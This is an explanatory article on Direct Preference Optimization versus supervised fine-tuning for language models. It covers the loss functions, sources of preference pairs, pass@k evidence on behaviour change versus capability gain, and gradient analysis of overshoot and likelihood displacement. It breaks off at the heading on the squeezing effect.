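# Direct Preference Optimization compared with supervised fine-tuning: where it changes behaviour and where it raises capability

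## The two training methods and the claim about their uses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods of further training a language model that can already produce text. SFT raises the probability of example answers. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers commonly run SFT first, then DPO. Banghua Zhu, an assistant professor at the University of Washington and co-founder of Nexusflow, teaches a rule of thumb for DPO in his short course *Post-training of LLMs* (2025). He says it is good for making small changes in how a model behaves and, when done well, also improves what the model can do more than SFT would.

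### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Developers first pretrain a network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, encyclopedias and code, training it to predict each next token. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. After "What is the capital of France?" it may go on with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of quiz questions are an ordinary kind of text. Post-training is further training, on much less data, that makes the model useful. An instruction-tuned model has had enough post-training to treat a prompt as a request and respond.

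Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI and reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Its post-training starts with SFT, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same sequence in Tülu 3, another open post-training recipe. This order is common practice, though the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that the DPO loss does not require it.

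The stages also differ in their training settings. *WildTrace* (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through all three, with two passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00008 for SFT and one pass at 0.000001 for DPO. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network's weights, and it was eighty times smaller for DPO. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the losses differ, but a method run with such gentle settings will tend to look like a method for small changes.

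### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training lowers by adjusting the weights. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. The SFT loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and example answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

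The second expression splits the answer into tokens and scores the model separately on each token $y_t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does not score the model on the prompt's tokens.

Zhu's course gives the example of a company that has built a chatbot on Meta's Llama model and wants it to introduce itself as Athene. For SFT, the company needs the prompt "Who are you?" and the answer "I'm Athene". If the model initially gives that answer a probability of 0.001 (the figures here are invented), the loss is 6.9. When training has raised the probability to 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and it would reach zero only at a probability of 1. The calculation doesn't include the answer "I'm Llama", which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

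### The DPO loss

DPO needs a preference pair: the same prompt with a chosen answer $y_c$, "I'm Athene", and a rejected answer $y_r$, "I'm Llama". It also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

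Each fraction compares an answer's probability now with its probability before DPO. The logarithm of that fraction is the answer's log-ratio, which is zero if the probability hasn't changed, positive if the answer has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely. Subtracting the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's and multiplying the result by the setting beta ($\beta$) gives the margin. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1. A large positive margin gives a number near 1, and therefore a loss near zero.

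Suppose the reference model gives "I'm Athene" a probability of 0.001 and "I'm Llama" 0.5, and after some training the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.25. The log-ratios are then 2.3 and −0.7. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.3, and the loss has fallen to 0.55 from 0.69, its starting value for any pair. The chatbot is still 25 times as likely to call itself Llama as Athene, because the margin measures change relative to the reference model and doesn't determine either final probability.

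Beta sets how far the probabilities must move before the loss becomes small. With beta at 1 instead of 0.1, the same change in probabilities gives a margin of 3 and a loss of only 0.05, so moving them further would reduce the loss very little. This is why OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, says that a high beta keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour and a low one allows aggressive adaptation. OpenAI's platform accepts values from 0 to 2, and the guide's demonstration uses 0.1.

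The odd-looking log-ratios have a history. Before DPO, the standard way to use preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it, with a penalty of strength beta for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues took the known formula for the best possible model $\pi^*$ under that objective, written here in logarithms,

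$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and solved it for the reward $r$. The reward comes out as beta times the answer's log-ratio, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. That term is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But two answers to one prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. They then put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that people prefer one answer over another is the sigmoid of the difference in reward, and the DPO loss followed. The reward model and the reinforcement learning both drop out.

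DPO spread because of that simplicity. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, most open "aligned" models had been through only SFT. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn, with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

### Where the pairs come from

In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person marks the better one. Later recipes often don't use a human judge. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* lists 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, plus 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. Another 125,000 pairs had no judge, because a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a weak one from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every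 rejected answer. Ettinger and colleagues justify this method by arguing that the quality gap between the two answers (called the delta in the literature) matters more than the quality of either answer.

A developer can also make a pair by correcting the model's own answer, as Zhu suggests for identity. The developer asks the model "Who are you?", keeps its "I'm Llama" as the rejected answer, and changes the name to get the chosen one, so the two answers differ in one word. Zhu also warns in the course that DPO easily overfits to shortcuts, for example when every chosen answer contains certain words that the rejected answers lack. An identity dataset has this property, but there the distinguishing word is what the developer wants to teach. OpenAI builds its 500 demonstration pairs by having one model answer each customer's question twice, once under instructions to be outrageously friendly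 and once to be terse and cold.

Finally, the model can write both answers in a preference pair. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write several answers to each prompt. For open-ended requests, they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They skipped any problem where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, so a problem that the model never solves contributes no training signal.

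In all of these, "chosen" is a relative label. Raschka notes that a chosen answer may be only the better of two weak ones. DPO can still use such a pair, but SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model to reproduce a weak answer.

### On-policy, off-policy and online

In reinforcement learning, a model that produces outputs is called a policy. On-policy answers are written by the model being trained, and off-policy answers come from anywhere else, such as a person or another model. In a pair made by correction, the original "I'm Llama" is on-policy and the edited "I'm Athene" is off-policy. Both answers in Olmo 3's strong-and-weak pairs are off-policy.

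Offline DPO uses pairs that exist before training starts, while online DPO samples new answers from the model during training and ranks them. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Refreshing after every update makes the method fully online, and never refreshing makes it offline. They also tried refreshing every 5, 10 and 100 updates, which they call semi-online.

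The terms "offline" and "off-policy" get mixed up in practice. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because its dataset is static. But in Rafailov's recipe, both answers in each pair come from the model that DPO then trains, so the pairs are offline but on-policy at the first training step. They become off-policy only as the model moves away from its starting point.

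The French company Mistral ran SFT and then online DPO on Ministral 3, its released family of small models (*Ministral 3*, 2026). For each prompt, the current model generated two answers and a reward model ranked them. Online DPO loses some of the simplicity that made DPO popular, because it requires generating and ranking answers during training.

### What Zhu and OpenAI recommend

Zhu recommends SFT for large changes to a model: turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one, turning an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step, and getting a model to call tools. He also recommends it for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. He recommends DPO for small changes to a model's responses, such as changes to identity, multilingual answers, instruction following and safety, and also for improving capability. He holds that DPO, when done right,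 can beat SFT at improving capability because it is contrastive, meaning that it trains on bad answers as well as good ones, and that online DPO can do better still. The practical exercises listed for *Post-training of LLMs* illustrate only the first use of DPO. Students use it to change a chat assistant's identity, but they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to improve a model's mathematics.

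Ettinger and colleagues also support the second half of Zhu's claim, writing that preference tuning took Olmo 3's reasoning "beyond what SFT alone can provide". Raschka's description sounds more modest. In it, SFT teaches the model to follow instructions reasonably well, and DPO then adjusts preferences among answers that the model can already produce. Both accounts could be right about different tasks, and they could also disagree about what counts as a new capability.

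OpenAI's current DPO guide recommends running SFT on the preferred answers, or a subset of them, and then running DPO on the resulting model. (The company is winding down the fine-tuning platform that the guide documents, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027.) *Fine-Tuning Techniques* explains that a model that already leans towards the right answers needs smaller weight updates during DPO, so training is more stable and overfits less. It also says DPO is not good for "learning completely new tasks", and it lists correcting instruction-following failures as a use for SFT, whereas Zhu lists instruction following as a use for DPO.

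On this view, SFT and DPO are successive steps. Zhu's claim about capability treats them as competing methods, so testing it requires a fair control. If a model improves when DPO follows SFT, the improvement might come from the rejected answers, from new and better chosen answers, or just from more training. The natural control is chosen-only fine-tuning, which is SFT on the chosen answers of the same pairs. Raschka notes in passing that without the rejected answer, the update is ordinary SFT and no longer compares two answers.

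The claim therefore breaks up into propositions that could each turn out true or false on their own:

1. For small changes of behaviour, DPO does better than chosen-only fine-tuning. "Better" might mean that the new behaviour takes hold more firmly or that less of the old behaviour suffers, and a method could win on one count and lose on the other.
2. Identity, multilingual answers, instruction following and safety all respond to DPO in the same way. That is not obvious. Any model that can write "Llama" can write "Athene", but a model that barely knows Swahili will not answer well in it because somebody marked a Swahili answer as chosen.
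3. DPO can bring tasks within reach that the starting model failed even with good prompting and many attempts, as opposed to making it succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.
4. DPO raises scores on capability tests by more than SFT does when both start from the same model and use the same chosen answers.
5. Where DPO does win, the rejected answers are the reason.
6. Drawing the pairs online, from the model as it trains, adds to the advantage.
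7. DPO depends on SFT having come first, as OpenAI's workflow suggests. If so, part of what people credit to DPO belongs to the stage before it.

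## How to tell a change of behaviour from a gain in capability

Whether DPO enables a model to do new tasks depends on what counts as new. A model's behaviour changes when it becomes more or less likely to give answers it could already give. Its capability increases when it succeeds on tasks at which the starting model failed even with good prompting and many attempts. The chatbot that learns to call itself Athene has only changed its behaviour, because its owner could have got the same answer before training by putting the name in the prompt. A higher score on a mathematics test might reflect either. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between behaviour that a model can reach and behaviour that it reliably expresses.

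Researchers can check what the starting model could already do in two ways. One is to prompt it with clear instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. The other is to sample many answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if any answer is right. The share of problems solved in one attempt is called pass@1, and the share solved at least once in k attempts is called pass@k.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 16 times in a row is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, so it solves the problem at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it needs only four attempts to reach the same 97%. Its pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, has tripled, which helps a user who wants one answer a lot. But this isn't necessarily a new ability, because the model could already solve the problem before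 training.

Average pass@1 doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or just solves the same ones more often. Suppose two models both score 20% on a set of 100 problems. One solves each problem a fifth of the time, while the other always solves the same 20 and never solves the rest. Their pass@16 scores are 97% and 20%. If training then raises both models' pass@1 to 60%, the second must have learned to solve at least 40 new problems, but the first may not have learned to solve any.

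Taking exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

averaged over problems. The ratio is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that nearly all post-training is a change of behaviour. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (turning a base model into an assistant) teaches it which format to use with users. They ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as equal to or better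 than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

A small dataset can produce a good assistant, but that doesn't show that a large one adds nothing. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an essay on a discussion forum, objects that LIMA's evidence was unusually thin and included no benchmark tests. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is also a poor way to detect missing knowledge.

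In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the untuned base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same prompt and preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the models differed, the tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

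URIAL replaces training with a prompt that puts a general instruction and as few as three example answers, written in an assistant's style, before each request. Strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. By the prompting test, much of what those two models had gained as general assistants was behaviour.

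The token counts are weaker evidence than the prompting result. The base model picked each token as a continuation of the chat model's text, so it never had to start an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A single changed token, such as a minus sign, can also determine whether a mathematical solution is right. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

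Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program $P$ may use a model's weights $\theta$, this becomes

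$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared by program length.

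No procedure can compute the true minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and reported their lengths as upper bounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about 90 words of plain English) raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program that short can't hold much arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the weights.

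The last few points require far more bits. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas after post-training the length of the program made little difference beyond 10,000 bits. On this evidence, post-training mostly makes existing skill reachable with a short program. But it also raised the best score the search found, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the small model SmolLM3. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar problems, since post-training for both model families included GSM8K's training data. I would use the bit count to measure how superficial a change is, rather than to classify every change as either behaviour or capability.

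### Pass@k after reinforcement learning

The largest body of pass@k evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs tests on it. RLVR differs from DPO, but both can train a model to favour its own correct answers over its own incorrect ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the GRPO algorithm. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.4%, while pass@256 rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%. On a harder test set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Training three times as long raised pass@1 to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 to 63.9%.

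On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once under repeated sampling. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model solved 19, all among those 23. The base models were given no worked examples in the prompt, so better prompting might have widened their lead. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce and does not teach it new ones.

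They found a different result for distillation. After SFT on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base model at every k on the pass@k curve. This matters for Zhu's rule because SFT passed the capability test here, while the method that learns from bad answers failed it. However, the two models differed in their training data as well as their losses, since the distilled model learned from a much stronger teacher and the other learned only from its own attempts.

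Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one sample with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR and used a smaller model to check the reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts.

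Guessing is a problem with that many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. They also found one for five of six of the hardest AIME problems. Those samples are small, but the checker used in the reply was a fallible 8-billion-parameter model. Yue and colleagues also saw base models catch up on programming tasks, where guesses almost never pass the tests. The advantage reported in the reply was less apparent on MATH500 and absent on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

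In their reply, Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and prove only that rewarding correct answers then makes sound reasoning more likely on average. But training can reward sound reasoning only if it appears in the model's samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle to expanding a model's reasoning capacity, because the problems beyond its reach are the ones it never solves, and these provide no training signal. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO recipe for mathematics has the same limitation, since it skips such problems.

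Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, but one training run is too little evidence for such a general claim. *AuXSpec* (2026) found clear expansion when a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of programs. Within 256 samples per problem, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and failed on one that the SFT model solved.

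Small differences at large k can also arise by chance. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after GRPO, using 256 samples per problem from each version. Averaged over five benchmarks, the trained model newly solved 5.4% of problems and no longer solved 6.3%. But if a model has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Two runs of the *same* model would therefore solve somewhat different sets of problems, and researchers should measure that difference before attributing any gains or losses to training.

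### Scores that rise without a gain in capability

SFT can also change style without raising capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train models, now very old, on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model imitated ChatGPT's style well, writing a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13% before training. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

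When the researchers instead trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions of that kind, its score rose to 22. Training the same starting model with the same loss therefore lowered or raised accuracy depending on the data. The rise might still not be a capability gain by the definition used here, since nobody checked whether the base model could produce those facts with a better prompt or more attempts. Gudibande and colleagues regard fine-tuning as mainly a way to extract knowledge from pretraining.

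The crowd workers missed the factual errors because the answers were fluent, confident and well organised. GPT-4, acting as a judge, showed the same trends. This kind of bias can affect both the training data for DPO and the test scores. If a judge favours long answers with headings and lists, the chosen answers will tend to have those features, and DPO will push the model towards them (it often makes answers longer). When the same kind of judge then scores the trained model, the score rises whether or not the content has improved. Comparing answers of similar length helps, and so does using questions whose answers a program can check.

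Automatic checking can make a change in format look like a gain in capability. A program usually has to find the final answer in the text before it can mark it, for example by looking for a box or a set phrase. If a model gets 60% of problems right but boxes its answer only half the time, equally often for right and wrong answers, it scores 30%. Training on a few hundred examples of boxed answers could double its score without improving its mathematics. Researchers can detect this by using a more forgiving extractor or by putting examples of the format in the base model's prompt. Pass@k reveals it only if the base model uses the box at least occasionally.

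Contamination, where a model has seen test questions or similar ones in training, can bias the comparison in either direction. If the questions were in the pretraining data, the base model can recall solutions given enough tries, so post-training appears to add nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect that MATH500 is contaminated in this way and put more weight on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after their base model's training data ended. If related questions appear only in the post-training data, improvement from practice on that kind of test can look like a general gain.

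### Cases that are hard to classify

Concise reasoning is hard to classify because the result depends on the token limit. *Flat-RLVR* allowed 1,024 tokens per answer on MATH500, while Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384. A model that always uses 1,500 tokens to solve a problem fails under the smaller limit however many times it tries, while a version trained to be brief succeeds. Measured by pass@k, that is a new capability, and a user of a product with a strict token limit would agree. Under the larger limit, both versions can solve the problem and only the length differs. I'd call it a change of behaviour, but a claim either way has to include the limit.

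When a task requires exact formatting, the length of the output can determine whether an improvement looks like a change of behaviour or a gain in capability. Suppose a task requires 500 tokens of computer-readable output, one error spoils it, and the model gets each token right with probability 0.99. The whole output is then correct 0.7% of the time. Raising the per-token probability to 0.999 makes it correct 61% of the time. The starting model would still have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, so pass@256 suggests a change of behaviour. With 2,000 tokens, the same per-token improvement raises the success rate from about two in a billion to 14%. The starting model would almost certainly fail in any practical number of tries, so the same test would suggest a gain in capability.

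The boundary between behaviour and capability depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. The distinction is still useful at realistic numbers of attempts. But a gain on a long task may come from many small improvements in reliability, and for the person using the model, a task that used to fail now works.

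### The arms of a fair comparison

Even a genuine capability gain after DPO wouldn't show that DPO beats SFT. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare their own method with released DPO models and state that they did not match the training data or the computing cost. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a comparison of that kind can't tell us which loss did better. A fair experiment needs several arms, all with the same starting model, test prompts and token limit:

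- The starting model itself, with no further training but with a good prompt and many samples. Without this arm, nobody can tell a capability gain from a change of behaviour.
- Chosen-only fine-tuning.
- DPO on the same pairs.
- Chosen-only fine-tuning with as much computing as DPO used. DPO processes two answers for every one in SFT and also needs the reference model's probabilities, so a pass over the data costs roughly two to three times as much.
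- DPO on reversed pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. If scores still rise, the direction of the preferences cannot be the cause.

Each method also needs to be tuned separately. A learning rate that works for SFT may be high enough to damage a model under DPO, while DPO's may be too low for SFT to have much effect, as the eighty-fold difference in the WildTrace runs suggests. Researchers should therefore search over learning rates and numbers of passes for both methods, and over beta for DPO, with a similar budget for each. They should choose the settings on problems that are not in the test set, because picking the best of twenty DPO runs by test score and comparing it with a single SFT run would favour DPO even if the two methods were equally good.

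## What the mathematics of the two losses predicts

SFT and DPO can push the same weight in opposite directions while training on the same chosen answers. A model much simpler than a neural network shows why. Describe each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, such as its length, its number of headings, or a 1 if it contains the word "Athene" and a 0 if it doesn't. Give the model one weight per feature, and let

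$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y) - \log Z_\theta(x)$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the features. The second is a normaliser, which makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A neural network learns its own features, which change during training, so predictions from this model may not hold for a neural network.

### The two gradients

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is minus the gradient. For SFT on an example answer $y$, that direction is

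$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\phi(x,y')\right]$$

The average over the model's own answers $y'$ comes from the normaliser. SFT therefore moves each feature's weight by the feature's value in the example minus the model's current average. For DPO, with $m$ for the margin, the direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\left[\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)\right]$$

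The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they affect only the size of the step. The model's average cancels because the chosen and rejected answers share a prompt. This leaves the chosen answer's value minus the rejected one's, scaled by beta and by $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same factor for neural networks and treats it as a learning rate that adapts to each pair.

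Suppose a model averages 5.9 headings per answer, the chosen answer has 3, and the rejected one has 2. SFT on the chosen answer pushes the weight on headings by 3 − 5.9 = −2.9, so the model will write fewer. DPO pushes it by 3 − 2 = +1, multiplied by 0.05 if beta is 0.1, so the model will write more.

Features that the two answers share drop out of DPO's update. If both are polite, in English and 200 words long, DPO leaves the weights for those features unchanged, whereas SFT changes the weight of any feature whose average under the model differs from its value in the example. A similar cancellation happens token by token in a real network. In the pair "I'm Athene" and "I'm Llama", the opening "I'm" has the same probability in both answers, so it contributes nothing to the margin. At the name, the preceding text is still identical, so DPO raises the score of "Athene", lowers the score of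 "Llama" and has no direct effect on the score of any other token. After the answers diverge, the cancellation is only approximate, because the same word now follows different text. It is therefore nearly complete for a pair made by correcting one word, and much weaker for a pair written by two different models.

### Why DPO can overshoot

The SFT push on the headings weight shrinks as the model's average number of headings falls, and it reaches zero at 3. DPO pushes the weight up at any average, whether 6 headings or 60, and the push weakens only as the margin grows.

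In this model, the normaliser cancels again and the two responses differ by one heading, so the margin is beta times the change in the headings weight. To bring the loss down to 0.05, the margin must reach 3, which with beta at 0.1 requires the weight to rise by 30. A rise of 1 makes each extra heading 2.7 times as likely as before, and a rise of 30 makes it about ten trillion times as likely. The model therefore writes headings everywhere long before the loss is small. This is how a real model in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), trained to prefer three headings to two, ended up averaging 81.

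Real pairs usually differ in many features, which all contribute to the margin, so no single weight has to move that far. Still, a low learning rate and a short run limit overshoot more than the loss does. Overshoot is a fault only for features like headings. If the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones by being more accurate, overshooting in that direction makes the model more accurate than its training data.

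### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With beta at 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin and loss, but the chosen answer has become about seven times as likely in the first case, while in the second its probability has fallen to 37% of what it was.

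Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. If a model minimises the DPO loss, then multiplying the probabilities of all the answers in the dataset by a common factor, and spreading the remaining probability over other answers in any way, gives another model that minimises it. In the two cases above, the factor is about one twentieth, applied to both answers, and the loss does not determine which other answers receive the probability removed from them.

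In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss also falls. In the headings example, this displacement begins with the first step. Raising the headings weight by 0.1 lowers the log-probability of the chosen three-heading answer by about 0.29 and that of the rejected two-heading answer by about 0.39, because the model already tends to write answers with more headings than either. Shifting it further toward answers with more headings therefore has to make the chosen answer less likely.

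The same arithmetic can do harm by reversing a model's answer. If a network places the words Yes, No and Never on a single scale at +1, −1 and −2, training it to prefer No to Never pushes it up the scale, towards Yes. Suppose it starts with No at 85%, Never at 10% and Yes at 5%. A push of two units changes these to 24%, 0.4% and 76%. The DPO loss falls because No has become more likely relative to Never, even though the most likely answer is now Yes.

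Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in real networks, which place words in thousands of dimensions. They trained small open models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 on average over ten prompts, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". They call a shift to tokens with similar meaning benign and a shift to tokens with opposite meaning catastrophic. The difference between the vectors that the network uses to score the chosen and rejected tokens determines which other tokens gain. When the two tokens are close in meaning, that difference may point in a direction unrelated to both.

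By contrast, Kim and colleagues' theory predicts that one training step on a single pair makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as happened in their one-pair experiment. The researchers saw many chosen answers become less likely only when they trained on a whole batch, which they attributed partly to similarity in meaning between answers. However, their theorem assumes that updating one answer does not affect the others. In a network, all answers share weights, and Razin and colleagues' experiments show that this sharing is enough to cause displacement even with one prompt and two one-word answers.

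For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of which pairs are risky. A network predicts each token from a hidden vector, its internal summary of the text so far. Writing $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 pairs picked at five levels of this score. The probability of the chosen answers fell further at higher scores and rose at the lowest level. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

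The average log-ratio of the chosen answers can fall without any damage to the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) relays an argument that this fall is inevitable. If SFT has already taught the model to produce the chosen answers about as often as they occur in the data, their average log-ratio equals minus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Almost any further change will therefore lower the average. For instance, if a model gives two good answers half the time each and training shifts this to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22. The fall isn't inevitable for chosen answers that the reference model would rarely write, since those have plenty of room to rise.

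### The squeezing effect

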